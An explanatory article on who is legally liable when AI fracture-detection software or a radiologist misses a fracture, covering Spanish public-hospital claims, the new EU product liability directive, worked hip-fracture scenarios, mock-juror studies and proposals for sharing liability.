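A patient harmed by a wrong report may be owed compensation, but the radiologist who signed it often does not pay it. In Spain's public hospitals, the patient claims against the health service. The software's manufacturer can also be liable, and new EU rules should make those claims easier to win. Published rulings about AI in radiology are hard to find, so lawyers mostly rely on general rules and experiments with mock jurors.

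### Four kinds of responsibility

Doctors have a *professional duty* to work carefully. Their employer or a disciplinary body enforces it and can act even if no patient was harmed, for example against a radiologist who signs reports without opening the images. The penalty may end the doctor's career, but it doesn't compensate anyone.

To get compensation for *negligence* in the United States or Germany, a patient has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The standard is what a competent doctor would do in the same circumstances. Missing a fracture is not automatically negligent, since even the radiologists in the hip study by Salzmann and colleagues missed 9–19% of the fractures that had not shifted.

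A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its staff. It can also be at fault itself, for instance if it lets untrained staff rely on the software or has no way to reach patients whose fractures are discovered later.

Under *product liability*, the manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The patient must still show that the software was defective, which is not the same as showing that it was wrong about one X-ray.

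### Claims against Spanish public hospitals

Under Law 40/2015, a patient injured in a Spanish public hospital must claim compensation from the public authority that runs it and cannot sue the doctor. Formally, this liability does not depend on fault, because the law covers damage from the "normal or abnormal" operation of a public service. But since no hospital can guarantee a cure, the courts ask whether the staff met the *lex artis*, the standard of good practice for the particular case.

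The patient has one year to file the claim, counted from the injury or from when its lasting effects are clear. The authority then collects the records and a report from the department involved. If it has not decided within six months, the patient can treat the claim as rejected and go to the administrative courts, where judges decide without a jury.

If the authority pays, it recovers money from the employee only for intent or gross negligence. A radiologist who overlooked a faint line on an X-ray would normally pay nothing. So even if the radiologist is solely responsible for the diagnosis, as Aragón's health department says, an injured patient doesn't have to seek compensation from the radiologist.

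Spanish courts can also award part of the damages for a *lost chance* when it is uncertain whether a correct diagnosis would have changed the outcome. If prompt treatment would have given a patient a 60% chance of avoiding a major operation, the court might award roughly 60% of the full damages.

A defective product complicates such claims. In December 2020, Spain's Supreme Court held that a public hospital did not have to pay for harm caused by a toxic liquid used in eye operations, and that the patient should claim against the manufacturer. The court reasoned that the product was authorised, the surgeons had used it correctly and its toxicity emerged only later. A health service could use the same argument about a hidden fault in fracture software, but the argument would be weaker because a radiologist can check the software's result against the X-ray, whereas a surgeon cannot see that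 a liquid is toxic.

### The new EU rules on defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. Its definition of a product includes software, which the old definition did not mention. The manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, and no contract can limit that liability towards the patient.

A patient who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. For a missed hip fracture, this might include the software's score for that part of the image, the threshold in use, test results for hips and complaints from other hospitals. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

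The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, the court presumes part of this in certain situations:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect.
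- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under recital 48 of the directive, a patient who relies on the last one does not have to explain how the AI system works. This addresses a problem raised in the 2025 review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error and who was at fault.

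The change could be large in Spain. The law firm Bird & Bird describes a 2021 judgment in which an appeal court in Barcelona required "conclusive" proof of causation and refused to rely on probability. A patient with a missed fracture could rarely meet that standard, because the best evidence about the software is its error rates, which only give probabilities.

Even under the new rules, it is unclear when fracture software counts as defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a manufacturer states that its software finds 90% of fractures, and it does, the software has performed as described even when it misses a patient's fracture. A patient would have a better case if the software found far fewer hip fractures than the manufacturer claimed, or if an update had made it worse.

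Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. RBfracture's sensitivity in Munich was 61%, well below Rayvolve's, but a patient would still have to show that it was below what people could expect from any such product.

Manufacturers will probably reply that their instructions tell the doctor to check the whole image. The court must consider both those instructions and the "reasonably foreseeable use" of the product. Researchers have documented automation bias for years, so a manufacturer can foresee that some doctors will search less carefully after a negative AI result. A design that makes this more likely could arguably be defective even if it comes with a warning.

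If a defect and a doctor's mistake both contributed to the injury, the doctor's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the compensation from the hospital under national law.

### Which products and countries the rules cover

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December" until a correction in May 2026.) The old rules continue to apply to earlier products, probably including the software that Aragón installed in late 2025. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a substantial modification after the cut-off may bring an older product under the new rules. An update adding a network that also detects tumours might qualify, but a small correction to how boxes appear presumably would not.

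Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the product went on sale. Under the new rules, they can't do so for software if the defect comes from an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that software remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it.

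EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most will be late. In early November, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), and 13 countries, including Spain and France, had reported no significant progress. At the end of November, Europa Press' *Fundación CEFI apuesta por implantar la exoneración de responsabilidad* (2026) still described Spain's new law as forthcoming. The article covered a report on medicines by 14 lawyers, who warned that a generous version of the presumptions would in effect reverse the burden of proof.

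Until Spain acts, Articles 128 to 146 of its consumer law still apply, as Carrasco Perera (2024), a professor of civil law, points out. A patient generally can't rely on an EU directive against a private company. Spanish judges would have to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. A patient who was still worse off because of the delay might have a claim against the Spanish state.

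The directive does not cover negligence by doctors or hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. It formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). A Spanish patient may therefore soon benefit from presumptions against the manufacturer, but not from any new EU presumptions against the hospital.

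In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products too. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to report late in 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### One missed hip fracture, four versions

Suppose a 78-year-old woman falls at home and arrives at a Spanish public hospital with a painful hip. The X-ray shows a faint break in the neck of the femur, with the fragments still in place, but the hospital sends her home. Nine days later the fragments have moved, and she needs an artificial joint instead of a few screws. Because the fall caused the fracture, her claim covers only the harm from the delay.

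*The software flagged the fracture and the radiologist dismissed the flag.* The woman would claim against the health service. She would have to show that a competent radiologist would have recognised the fracture or asked for a CT or MRI scan. She would have a weak claim against the manufacturer, because the software found the fracture.

The red box alone does not prove this, since about a third of such flags in Budapest were false, but it does show that the radiologist had a reason to look again at that spot. The most important evidence would be the original image, the marked copy, when the radiologist opened the copy, and any note of why they rejected the box. An expert who already knows about the fracture will see it more easily, so a fairer test would be to mix the patient's X-ray with others and ask several radiologists to read them all.

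If the software misses a fracture and the radiologist agrees with the negative result, the patient could claim against both the health service and the manufacturer. The negative result would not excuse the radiologist, who still has to read the image, but it might be some evidence that the fracture was hard to see.

Even if no competent radiologist could have seen the break, the patient's claim could still succeed. If she could not put weight on her leg, the doctor who examined her may have had to order a further scan regardless of the report. The case would then depend far more on the notes of that examination than on the radiologist's signature.

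A single miss would not be enough for her claim against the manufacturer. She would also need the software's version number, its settings and its results for similar hips. If the score was 49% and the threshold 50%, the case might depend on why the manufacturer chose that threshold. Her claim would be much stronger if the company had known for months that an update missed more hip fractures.

*The emergency doctor acted on a wrong output before any report.* In this version, the software gives a negative result on Friday night, the emergency doctor discharges the woman, and the radiologist correctly reports a fracture on Monday. Because the radiologist made no mistake, the claim would be about the emergency doctor's decision and how the hospital organised the night shift, including whether it expected junior staff to discharge patients based on a negative result and whether it had told them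 that such results can be wrong.

What caused the harm also depends on when the fragments moved. If they moved on Saturday, the discharge came too soon for the report to help. If they moved on Thursday because nobody had called the patient since Monday, the recall system failed. The hospital would need a record of when the output appeared, when the doctor opened it, when the patient left, when the radiologist signed and whether anyone called her. The manufacturer could also be liable if the software was defective.

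*The hospital used the software outside its intended purpose.* Suppose the manufacturer sells the software as a support for doctors, but under the hospital's protocol, patients with a negative result go home without a doctor reading their X-rays. The woman's main claim would be against the health service for adopting the protocol. She would have to show that a doctor reading the X-ray or examining her would probably have acted differently. If the fracture was invisible on the X-ray and she could walk without much pain, the protocol may have made no difference.

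The manufacturer would argue that the hospital misused its product. That defence would be weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, and weaker still if the manufacturer's sales staff had recommended the protocol. Under the new directive, the hospital could itself count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it into service. Retraining the network on the hospital's own images might count as a substantial modification. It is less clear that a new discharge protocol modifies the software, or that a public hospital acts "in the course of a commercial activity", which the definition of putting into service requires. The evidence would be the instructions for the installed version, the protocol, the minutes of whoever approved it, and the sales correspondence.

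### What mock jurors think of a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Court rulings may stay scarce for some time. Most malpractice claims in the United States are settled outside the public record, and the rest take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains. Insurers handle the settlements too, so hospitals could learn more from insurers' claims data than from a handful of judgments. Meanwhile, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues have asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

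Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist being sued over a missed abnormality. Participants were more inclined to blame the radiologist if AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein warns that this could leave radiologists worse off in court than if they had used no AI. Participants were more lenient when the AI had missed the abnormality too, or when they learned the AI's error rate. A radiologist sued for rejecting a correct flag may therefore want the jury to hear how many of the software's other flags were false.

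A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied when the radiologist read the scan. The 282 participants read about a patient who had permanent brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had correctly flagged on a CT scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after the warning, and found no bleed either time. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

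Penn State describes this as almost 50% more likely, but the two figures give about 40%. If the groups were of equal size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. This is a large effect for a change in workflow, but even with two readings, more than half of the participants sided against the radiologist. AJMC (2026), an American managed care journal, notes that the experiment doesn't show whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. The participants also read a short text on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other.

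These results could encourage radiologists to go along with the software. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State. He expects patients to have more scans and anxiety as a result. If radiologists became afraid to reject flags from a hip detector with a specificity of 73%, like the one described earlier, more than a quarter of patients without a fracture would have unnecessary tests or treatment.

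European judges may assess liability differently from American jurors. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore presented the same invented case to 248 German doctors, 1,358 German laypeople and 1,202 American laypeople. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

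When the AI recommended the standard dose, German doctors rated a colleague who accepted it 6.0 on average and one who rejected it 5.3. American laypeople gave 5.5 and 4.7, and German laypeople 5.2 and 4.7. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, no group's ratings differed clearly between a doctor who accepted it and one who rejected it. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario.

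Every average was above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to find even the lowest-rated decision fairly reasonable. A chemotherapy dose is also quite different from a box on an X-ray. But the pattern suggests a risk for the doctor in the hip case. If good practice already called for a scan and the software also flagged the hip, a doctor who ordered no scan went against both, and participants found that combination the least reasonable.

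### Is it fair to blame the radiologist?

Many radiologists find it unfair that they should answer for software they did not choose or build. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. People should be responsible only for what they can control.
2. Radiologists cannot inspect how the software reached its result.
3. They have too little time to check the result properly.
4. They therefore cannot control the software's errors and should not be responsible for them.

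Negligence law already partly reflects the principle that people should answer only for what they can control. It requires reasonable care, so a radiologist who searched the whole image and missed a fracture that most colleagues would have missed should not be found negligent. The mock-juror experiments give some reason to doubt that juries always apply this standard when AI found the fracture.

Radiologists can't inspect the network, but they don't need to, because they can look at the X-ray and decide for themselves whether the bone is broken. A doctor cannot check a blood analyser's result in the same way by looking at the blood. The inability to inspect the network would matter much more if software started to detect fractures that no human can see on the image.

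Lack of time is the strongest reason for holding nobody liable for a wrong report, and reading every image twice would leave radiologists with even less time. Radiologists rarely set their own pace, though. If the hospital planned its staffing on the assumption that the software would save time, the hospital should answer for what happens when it doesn't. Lack of time therefore supports moving liability to the hospital much more than it supports holding nobody liable.

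Defenders of the radiologist's responsibility argue that a signature is worth something only if someone answers for it. If radiologists could blame the software for every error, they would have less reason to check, and hospitals could cut reading time while still promising patients that a specialist had validated the result. This is a good reason to require radiologists to read carefully, but not to hold only them responsible, because a signature can also shield those who bought the software and set the workload. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked with Bernstein, told AJMC (2026) that software companies usually have little exposure to liability, "leaving individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag".

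### Proposals for sharing liability

Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm from AI. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to carry the responsibility, while another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

Sharing liability with the manufacturer would give it a reason to improve the software, but the shares are hard to decide. If the software and the radiologist both miss a fracture, a fixed split ignores how visible the fracture was and how much time the radiologist had. A fixed split could also hurt the patient, who would have to pursue two parties for one injury. The new directive avoids this by letting the patient recover full compensation from a liable manufacturer, which can dispute the shares with the hospital afterwards.

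Industry representatives object to the cost. At the Spanish event on medicines that Europa Press covered, Óscar Guinea of the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, estimated that the new directive could raise insurance premiums by about 40%. His forecast covers products in general, so makers of fracture software might face a larger or smaller increase.

Another option is to make the hospital liable for every error in its diagnostic process, whether a person or software made it. Spain's public system is already close to this, but patients normally still have to show poor practice. The hospital controls staffing, training and the choice of software, so it is well placed to prevent errors. But it knows less about the software than the manufacturer does, and in a public system taxpayers would pay for defects in a company's product. Hospitals could sign contracts that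 require the manufacturer to reimburse them, though a small company might go bankrupt before it could pay.

Some countries compensate injured patients without establishing who was at fault. Denmark's scheme, for example, covers injuries that an experienced specialist would have avoided. Such a scheme would suit the woman with the hip fracture, who needs money and care more than a finding about automation bias. Critics worry that these schemes weaken the incentive to be careful. The new directive allows countries to set up schemes for patients who cannot recover damages from anyone under its rules, but does not require them to.

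AJMC mentions a suggestion from the Johns Hopkins Carey Business School that health care could learn from how aviation handles litigation. In the United States, courts cannot use the national safety board's conclusions about the cause of an accident in a claim for damages, which makes it easier for people to speak openly to investigators. A similar rule could encourage radiologists to report cases in which they followed the software into an error. Patients' lawyers could fairly object that those reports might be the only evidence of what went wrong. A hospital could partly address this by protecting what staff tell investigators but giving the patient the images, the software's output and the record of who opened them and when.
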